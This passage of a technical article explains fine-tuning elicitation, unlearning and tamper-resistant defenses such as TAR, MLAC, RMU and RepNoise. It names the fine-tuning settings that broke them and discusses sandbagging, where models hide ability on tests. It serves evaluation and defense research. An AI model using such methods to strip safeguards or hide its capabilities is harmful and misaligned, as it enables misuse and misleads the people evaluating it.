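# Defenses against fine-tuning elicitation and how to evaluate a model that may resist it

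## What fine-tuning elicitation measures and what it means to resist it

Fine-tuning elicitation means training an AI model further to reveal abilities that it does not show when prompted. AI companies and government institutes use it to judge how dangerous a model could be, since a model may refuse a question or answer it badly even though it has learned what a good answer requires. Some developers also try to make models on which this training fails, so that people who download them cannot restore the knowledge or behavior that the developer removed. This protects against misuse but makes the model's abilities harder to measure, because training that fails for an attacker may also fail for an evaluator.

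### Kinds of fine-tuning

A large language model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. They then train it on far less data to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning is any training after pretraining. Anyone who has the weights can do it, so anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service.

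In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of the text that the model should produce. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text in a small batch of examples slightly more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable. RL can train a model to perform better than any demonstration the trainer has, but it cannot improve the model if no attempt earns a reward.

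The methods also differ in how much they can teach. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, roughly estimates that a supervised example carries information in proportion to its length, while an RL attempt carries about one bit, however long it is. A short RL run can therefore teach a model few new facts. If it produces a large gain, the weights probably already held most of what the task needed.

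Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual cheap alternative. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ with an inner dimension of 16 contain about 131,000 in total. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3 and a third of the memory. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning for RL and for small and medium supervised datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store.

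### Lower and upper bounds

A model that gets 40% on a test when prompted can score at least 40%, but we don't know from that result whether a better prompt, a search tool or a week of training would raise its score to 80%. Let $C(B)$ be the highest score anyone could get from the model with a budget $B$ of money, data and skill. Ignoring sampling noise, every evaluation within that budget gives a score $s \le C(B)$. Further evaluations may raise the best score so far, but it remains a lower bound on $C(B)$.

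Safety decisions need an upper limit $U$ such that $C(B) \le U$. Developers base their safeguards on the results of dangerous-capability tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that developers who underestimate a model's capabilities could deploy a dangerous one with too few safeguards. (Sandbagging means hiding ability during a test.) With open weights, the mistake is also permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

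The gap between a prompted score and a fine-tuned one can be very large. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model scored 0.0 on one biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer. The team then used RL to reward compliance with unsafe requests and to train the model on biology tasks with a web browser, which raised its score above that of human experts. Part of the gain came from removing the refusals and part from added skill. The team assumed an attacker with strong technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. The result would be hard to interpret without knowing that budget.

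The fine-tuned score is just another value of $s$. It supports an upper limit only if we also assume that no attacker within the budget would do much better than the evaluators did.

### WMDP and its guessing level

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge measures that knowledge with one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

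The questions test for dangerous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of the dangerous kind. One question, for instance, is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary gene-therapy material. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

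Blind guessing gives 25%, the level to which defenders hope to bring a model down, but a model can score higher without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio. A model that had learned only this habit during fine-tuning could look as if it had recovered a good deal of biology. They therefore used an 868-question subset, which leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. A score well below 25% would also be odd, since a model has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently.

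Inferring from a low score that a model lacks knowledge also assumes that nothing prevents the model from using knowledge it has. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this assumption on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. After treatment with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), a method for removing knowledge, it scored 24%, no better than guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score to 38%. Tampering attacks change a model's weights or internal activations, and the best of these raised the score to 71%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have missed most of what the model could do.

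This result was typical. Across 65 models given this kind of treatment, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the authors could not see, on 60. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning gives the more cautious estimate, though all 65 models derive from the same Llama model.

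### Refusal, suppression and ignorance

Behind the same poor score there can be three quite different states of the weights.

In refusal, the model has the knowledge but declines to use it. Fine-tuning only has to change a habit, so it should work quickly, with few examples and little loss of general ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defenses, and graded their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. For every model, at least one attack raised the grade above 0.74 and left general ability largely intact.

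Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but the model can no longer access it in the normal way. Unlearning is training after pretraining that aims to remove a body of knowledge, but it often only suppresses it. A common method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text. Fine-tuning should undo suppression with modest effort. It should also restore facts that the fine-tuning data never mentioned, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

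Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned that last expectation into a test. They begin from a definition of real removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the trained weights, and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

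$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

In other words, apart from chance, the weights after unlearning would have been the same if the true answer had been the other year. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so the test approximates it. The researchers take a set of independent facts that the developer meant to remove, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and then ask about the remaining fifth. The retraining cannot have taught the model those facts, so any it recovers must already have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, which means the unlearning methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

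A model is ignorant if it never learned the material. Fine-tuning should then teach it only what the new data contain, at about the same pace as any other model new to the material, and its accuracy on facts outside those data should stay near the guessing level. O'Brien and colleagues produced models close to this state by filtering dual-use biology out of the pretraining text. These models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant papers. In Che and colleagues' suppressed models, fine-tuning undid the suppression within 16 steps.

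### A definition of tamper resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes the problem as a game with two moves. A defender applies a safeguard $G$ and releases the weights $\theta_G$. An attacker with full access to the weights and limited compute then modifies them to produce $\theta_G'$. Two metrics, safety $S$ and general capability $K$, determine the outcome. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if $S(\theta_G')$ stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. The defender must also keep $K(\theta_G)$ high in the released model.

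An attacker with a large share of the compute used for pretraining could train a new model without any safeguard, and no defense inside the weights can prevent that. Resistance is therefore always relative to the attacker's compute budget. The budget assumed in this case was something like 500 steps of fine-tuning, which implies a much weaker attacker than the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

For hazardous knowledge, $S$ is the error rate on a forget set, the data whose content a defense should suppress, and $K$ is the accuracy on a retain set, the data on which performance should survive. Both terms can refer to test questions or training text. Tamirisa and colleagues test forgetting on WMDP questions and retention on the unrelated subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects. For training, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a November 2026 paper on unlearning, uses the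 papers and documents that accompany WMDP as its forget set and Wikipedia text as its retain set. For refusal safeguards, $S$ is instead the share of harmful requests that do not get a harmful answer.

Two metrics are needed because $S$ alone doesn't show whether the model is still useful. If the defender overwrites the weights with random noise, the model scores 25% on WMDP, a short fine-tuning run recovers nothing, and $S$ is as good as it can be, but the model is worthless. Real defenses can also damage the model, though less severely. Of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared, only TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks) resisted short fine-tuning runs, and its models often had difficulty producing fluent text.

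The attacker can cheat in the same way, because careless fine-tuning may produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to help with any. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model's score on a harder successor to MMLU falls by no more than a tenth.

The definition still leaves open how to combine the results of many attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report that RMU cut a model's score on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, and that the score after fine-tuning was 64.9%, averaged over 26 attacks. An average is a fair way to compare defenses, but it is the wrong figure for an upper limit because a real attacker needs only one attack that works.

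### What a low score after fine-tuning can mean

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on biology and it still scores 30% on WMDP-Bio. The model may never have learned the subject, a defense may be blocking fine-tuning from recovering what it learned, or the fine-tuning may have been done badly.

Bad runs are easy to produce. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an evaluator who uses the same rate for both can get a weak result without any error message. The choice of data can matter even more. Taylor and colleagues worked with password-locked models, which researchers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. One correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore full performance, but training on demonstrations of other tasks or against refusals was not. Evaluators using different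 training data would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the capability of the same model. Hyperparameter sweeps address this problem by searching over training settings for the strongest version of an attack. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack.

An evaluator can apply the same recipe to a model known to have the ability. If it fails there, the recipe is inadequate. If it succeeds, the evaluator has ruled out gross mistakes, but a defended model may need different settings from an undefended one. The evaluator therefore still cannot tell whether a failure on the model being tested is due to resistance or unsuitable settings.

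It is even harder to tell whether a model is resisting fine-tuning or lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger argue that the speed of recovery can't reliably settle this. Hidden knowledge should return faster than new knowledge is learned, but there is no reliable baseline for how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. A defense built to slow fine-tuning would also make hidden knowledge look missing. Deeb and Roger's own test doesn't need a baseline, but it is conclusive only when the model recovers held-out facts, which shows that they were in the weights. If the model doesn't recover them, they may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to reach them.

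The opposite error is also possible, because fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities. Taylor and colleagues saw scores rise in some models that had not been hiding anything. This is a serious problem for an accusation of sandbagging. It matters much less for an upper limit, which should include any ability that an attacker can teach within the budget.

How strongly a low score indicates a lack of ability thus depends on what the evaluator knows about the model's history. gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill. Wallace and colleagues could reasonably attribute this to a lack of ability because their own company had trained the model and knew which safeguards it had added. An outside evaluator with the same score and only the weights would have had to argue for that conclusion.

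## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks

A developer can attack its own model before anyone else does by fine-tuning a copy on hazardous text. It then measures how much the copy relearns and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective next time. TAR repeats this process hundreds of times. This can work only because two sets of weights with identical outputs may respond very differently to further training.

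### Same output, different training

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Call the weights $u$ and $v$, and let the model's only output be their product. The attacker wants the output to be 1, so fine-tuning minimizes the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$$

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves each weight down the slope of the loss:

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,(uv-1)\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\,(uv-1)\,u$$

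Suppose the defender can release the model with weights $(u, v)$ set to $(1, 0)$, $(0.01, 0)$ or $(100, 0)$. All three versions output 0, so nobody could tell them apart by using them. Because $v$ starts at 0, the first fine-tuning step leaves $u$ unchanged and moves $v$ to $\eta u$, so the new output is $\eta u^2$.

| Released weights | Output at release | Output after one step at rate 0.1 | Rate that gives output 1 in one step |
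|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $(0.01, 0)$ | 0 | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| $(100, 0)$ | 0 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

From $(0.01, 0)$ the loss is so flat that training is very slow. At a learning rate of 0.1, the output takes more than fifty steps to pass 0.5, compared with six steps from $(1, 0)$. From $(100, 0)$ the loss is so steep that the first step far overshoots the target, and the second takes the output to almost 9 million.

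An attacker who tried only a few steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would think that both models resisted fine-tuning, but changing the rate defeats both. A rate of 0.0001 reaches the target in one step from the steep start. A rate of 10,000 does the same from the flat start, although in a real model a rate that high would ruin the rest of the network. A more sensible rate of 0.5 takes the output past 0.5 in 13 steps from the flat start.

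Real models are harder to attack than this because one learning rate has to suit billions of weights. A rate low enough for the steepest directions may be far too low for the flattest. The usual measure of this mismatch is the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, explain that steep curvature forces an attacker to use low learning rates, and so take more steps. They doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, since an attacker could then raise the rate.

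A large condition number does not guarantee slow training either. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the classical theory gives only an upper limit on training time, so an attacker may finish much sooner. The steep start above has a condition number of about 100 million, yet a single training step defeats it because the slope happens to point along the steep direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defense also needs a plateau, a region around the released weights where the slope of the harmful loss is small.

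Rosati and colleagues prove a more basic limit. For a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training, an attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore the original speed with only a linear increase in the model's size.

### Self-destructing models

Simulating attacks avoids having to control the curvature directly. The developer searches for weights from which attacks fail, whatever the geometric reason. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced this approach for language models. Their aim was to make adapting a released model to a harmful task as costly as training a new one from scratch. For an attacker with only $n$ examples of the task, they measure the advantage of starting from the released weights $\theta$ rather than from random weights $\theta_r$:

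$$E_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is the attacker's data, $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure, and $M$ is performance on the harmful task. A perfect defense brings $E_n$ to zero or below. The maximum over $f$ means that the attacker uses the best available procedure, so the definition includes a hyperparameter sweep.

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps, passing through weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. The outer loop then changes the original weights to raise the harmful loss at those points while keeping the loss on a desired task low:

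$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{desired}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

MLAC also trains the attacker's learning rate and final layer, so that the defense does not practice against a weak opponent.

When the harmful task is a yes-or-no question, the model can meet this objective with a very high loss by giving the wrong answer every time, but an attacker can then recover the right answers by reversing the model's answers. MLAC prevents this by letting the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the outputs before the algorithm measures the loss.

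Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not their gender. Even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples when the biographies included gendered pronouns, so the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their" to give the pretrained model an advantage that the defense could remove. After 50,000 outer steps, they attacked the defended model, using 50 trials to find the best attack settings and repeating the search six times. The defended model learned to identify gender about as badly as a random one, but it could still learn to identify professions.

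An older method that removes information from the current weights, without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attacks. MLAC with only 16 simulated steps resisted attacks of up to 1,000 steps. If that result carried over to large models, developers could protect against long attacks by simulating short ones.

The experiment, though, used only one pair of tasks and a model far too small to be dangerous. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work, including attacks that train adapter layers, which are a small set of added weights like those used in LoRA.

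Several later defenses use the same basic form. In a survey of fifteen defenses, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write it as

$$L_{\text{defense}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $R$ penalizes whatever the defender does not want to see after the attack. MLAC and TAR simulate many steps and try to keep the attacked model bad at the harmful task. Booster simulates one step and penalizes any resulting fall in the harmful loss. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it trains the attacked model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token, so that a successful attack leaves the attacker with a useless model.

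### The TAR algorithm

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the two-loop approach to a modern chat model. TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge they used one called Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its internal activations on forget-set text line up with those vectors. Next-token training on the retain set preserves other abilities. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations and $r(x)$ for the random vectors, the objective is

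$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\,1 - |\cos(h_\theta(x),\, r(x))|\,\big] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss.

The inner loop then simulates an attack. For biosecurity, TAR picks one of six attacks, each with 64 steps of supervised fine-tuning that updates every weight. The six combine two learning rates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, with three kinds of data: biology passages from a web corpus, a separate biology dataset, and harmless text followed by biology passages. TAR includes the third kind because an attack that mixed harmless text with biology passages had broken earlier versions of the method.

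After the simulated attack, TAR computes a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$, which is low if the attack failed. It uses the fifth of the forget data that the simulated attacks never use, so the defense has to block knowledge of the subject rather than particular passages. Simulating separate attacks of many lengths would take a lot of compute, so TAR evaluates the loss at points along a single 64-step run, for example every fourth step, and treats each point as the end of a shorter attack.

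The developer now needs to know how to change the original weights $\theta$ to lower this loss, but the attacked weights $\theta'$ depend on $\theta$ through as many as 64 updates. If the attack adds a total change $\Delta(\theta)$, so that $\theta' = \theta + \Delta(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \left(I + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

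The derivative of $\Delta$ takes too much compute to calculate for a model with eight billion weights, so TAR treats it as zero. In this straight-through approximation, TAR applies the gradient at the attacked weights unchanged to the original weights.

The missing term describes how a slightly different starting point would have changed the attack, as in the two-weight example. Omitting it matters more when the attack steps are larger. Suppose the defender wants to lower the output after one attack step at rate 0.1. At $(1, 0)$ the exact gradient of that output is $(0.2, 0.91)$ and the approximation gives $(0.1, 1)$, which points in nearly the same direction. At $(100, 0)$ the exact second component is about −99,900, but the approximation gives +100 and would push $v$ the wrong way. TAR therefore relies on the simulated attack's steps being small enough for the approximation to point in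 roughly the right direction.

To keep the model useful, TAR adds a retain loss. It combines next-token training on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from those of $\theta_{G_0}$, the model with only the initial safeguard:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\,L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \rVert_2^2\,\big]$$

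The full objective is then

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the held-out forget data. The two $\lambda$ weights set the trade-off. In biosecurity, raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 cut the average score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also cut general accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

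### Entropy instead of the attacker's loss

An obvious choice for $L_{\text{TR}}$, which MLAC used, is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. For a language model, the attacker's loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with maximizing it. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because $p$ can get arbitrarily close to zero, so training can diverge. The defense also raised the attacker's loss for only the first few steps of the attack. The loss then dropped and stayed low, so an attacker could get past the defense by continuing to train.

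TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is highest when the model assigns equal probability to all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, so its predictions contain no information about which token comes next. For Llama 3, with 128,256 tokens, the maximum is $\log V \approx 11.76$. With this loss, the defense eventually held through all 64 steps of the attack.

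The lack of an upper limit on cross-entropy cannot fully explain the difference, because the cross-entropy version in this comparison capped the loss and still protected only the early steps. The straight-through approximation is a plausible reason. With it, an outer loop that maximizes the attacker's loss essentially takes the attacker's own step in reverse. The released model starts at a higher loss, but the attacker can bring it back down the same way. Entropy does not depend on which token is correct, so maximizing it does not simply reverse the attack. A confidently wrong model may also still contain the right answer, as in MLAC's yes-or-no loophole, whereas a uniform prediction does not reveal it.

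Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value, rather than only raise its starting point. They also adapted MLAC to the same chat model, using the capped loss. In biosecurity, MLAC resisted the attacks less well than TAR, with an average post-attack score of 50.6% compared with TAR's 35.2%. Its general accuracy was also lower than TAR's, at 49.1%.

For refusal safeguards, TAR needs a different outer loss because the model should keep refusing rather than produce noise. It uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favor one response over another. This loss is low if the model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack.

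### The results claimed in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 750 outer steps for each hazardous domain. They then attacked it in 26 ways for biosecurity and 24 ways for each of the other domains. They ran most attacks for 500 steps and repeated each one with three random seeds. They reported the following percentages, where general accuracy is the score on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

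| Domain | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, RMU after attack | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On these figures, TAR was far ahead of anything else at the time, but later tests overturned much of the claim. For example, Rosati and colleagues brought a TAR model back above 60% on WMDP-Bio within about 126 steps at four of five learning rates.

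Biosecurity is the most informative domain because the undefended model scored furthest above guessing there, so its score had the most room to fall. In the other two domains, it scored less than 23 points above guessing.

An experiment that removed one part of TAR at a time showed that almost all of the resistance came from the simulated attacks, while Random Mapping mainly lowered the starting score. With Random Mapping alone, the model scored 27.3% on biosecurity at release, but its average rose to 61.6% after attack. With simulated attacks alone, it scored 47.3% at release and averaged 35.5% after attack, about the same as full TAR's average after attack. This drop is odd because most of the attacks trained the model on biology.

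General damage to the model may be part of the explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, accuracy on unrelated subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to preserve the model's usefulness. That is reasonable when the concern is an attacker, but for someone measuring capability, a score near 25% may come from a model that the attack has broken, so it is weak evidence of what a gentler attack could recover.

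### Attacks that got through

The biosecurity average hides a sharp split. In 18 of the 26 attacks, the TAR model ended at 30% or below. The other eight did much better:

| Attack | Scores on WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 68% and 62% |
| Learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ | 60% and 61% |
| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 53% and 52% |
| Adadelta, a different optimization algorithm | 43% and 44% |

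All of these change how the attack updates the weights. The simulated attacks used full fine-tuning, a single optimizer and two learning rates, both at least ten times higher than the one in the second row. Changing only the data did not defeat the defense. Attacks using a biology dataset that was not part of TAR's training left the model at 24%. TAR seems to have taught the model to resist a certain way of training rather than training on biology in general.

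The paper reports that TAR's robustness to LoRA varies and that some learning rates not used in training defeat it. An attacker who tried all 26 attacks and kept the best result would get 68%, only 2.5 points below the undefended model. TAR did better in the other domains, where no attack's average over three seeds exceeded 38%.

Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that developers can patch such weaknesses by adding the successful attack to the simulated set, and they give one good example. Adding the attack that trains on harmless text and then biology lowered the score after a related mixed attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. The patch worked even when the test attack reversed the order and trained on biology first. But a developer has to find the attack before release, and someone who downloads the weights can keep looking for new attacks afterwards.

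Refusal was much harder to protect. The test measured how often jailbreak prompts got harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average success rate was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. (The paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%, but both of its tables have 63.9%.) Three other defenses did worse than the ordinary model, at 74.5% to 84.8%, though two of them used different base models. TAR also made the released model less safe before any fine-tuning attack, with a jailbreak success rate of 31.4% against 14.7% for ordinary Llama, and it lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

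### Costs and corrections

TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the three domains. In biosecurity, Random Mapping accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost, and the simulated attacks for the other five. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes still worked in one test. After training on economics texts, the biosecurity model improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its hazardous score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Users may accidentally damage the model if their data includes material resembling the forget set, which could be a problem for a biology lab.

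The training also takes substantial computation. With one 64-step run per outer step, 750 outer steps require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, nearly a hundred times as many as a single 500-step test attack. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs and had to move part of the optimizer's data into ordinary memory to fit everything. When they compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer attacks gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computation. They name scaling to larger models as an open problem.

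The paper's main claim became weaker between versions. An earlier version reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", based on 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and gave an average biosecurity score of 31.3% after attack. The version published in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of steps and gives an average score of 35.2%.

A software fault caused part of the change. Outside researchers had noticed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues then found that a software library had been replacing the random seeds they set with a default, so their test attacks had used only data orders from the simulated attacks. After fixing this, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, but after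 that it differed between runs.

The retain set used to train the first TAR models also contained a good deal of forget-set material, so training preserved some of what it was meant to suppress. This left the models open to attacks through prompts alone. Retraining on cleaned data fixed the problem.

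## Other defenses applied after pretraining

TAR simulates attacks, which takes tens of thousands of training steps. Most other defenses skip the simulation or cut it to a single step. They directly change properties of the released model in ways that should make fine-tuning harder, such as the activations that harmful text produces, the gradients an attacker would follow, or the curvature of the attacker's loss.

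### Pushing activations toward noise

RMU, the common unlearning method that disrupts activations on hazardous text, trains only a few of the model's lower layers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its objective as

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

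Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for all tokens of hazardous text toward the same point. The layers above then receive the same vector whatever the text is about, so they have little to base a prediction on. The distortion starts abruptly when a hazardous keyword appears and lasts for the rest of the prompt.

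According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower a model's score on WMDP-Bio without greatly lowering its general ability, as measured by MMLU. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods but proposes a less destructive alternative that removes only the information that predicts the next token and preserves the variety of the activations.

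RMU's objective does not account for further training. The upper layers keep whatever knowledge they had, so an attacker only has to get the lower layers to pass on normal activations again. This would explain why fine-tuning undoes RMU so easily.

RepNoise was an attempt to go deeper. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, combined three terms:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

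The stability term is the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the same loss on harmful text with a minus sign, which trains the model to predict such text badly. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise at each layer.

The case for the noise term comes from information theory. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the activations it produces and $Y$ the output. Because $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $Z$, the data processing inequality gives

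$$I(Y; X) \le I(Z; X)$$

If $Z$ is pure noise, the right-hand side is zero and no later layer can recover anything about the text. Rosati and colleagues connect this to fine-tuning by treating training as a random path through the space of possible weights. The chance of reaching harmful weights in a given time depends on how far the loss must fall and how large the gradients are along the way. They prove that, in a simplified version of this model, the chance is lowest when training starts from weights that minimize $I(X; Z)$.

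The weakness is that the inequality applies only to the released weights. The attacker's first update changes the activations, and the network still receives the full harmful text as input. Experiments are needed to determine how soon that information reaches the later layers again.

In the experiments reported in 2024, the attacks trained Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After training on 10,000 pairs, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score reached only 0.12 or 0.13. Without the noise term, the same defense ended at 0.70 or higher, so the protection depended on the noise. The paper also claims that RepNoise preserves general ability and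 resists kinds of harm missing from its training data, provided they come from the same distribution.

All three learning rates in that test lay between $3\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, a narrow range. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked a RepNoise model at $10^{-4}$, just above that range, over half of its answers were harmful.

### Rotating and perturbing activations

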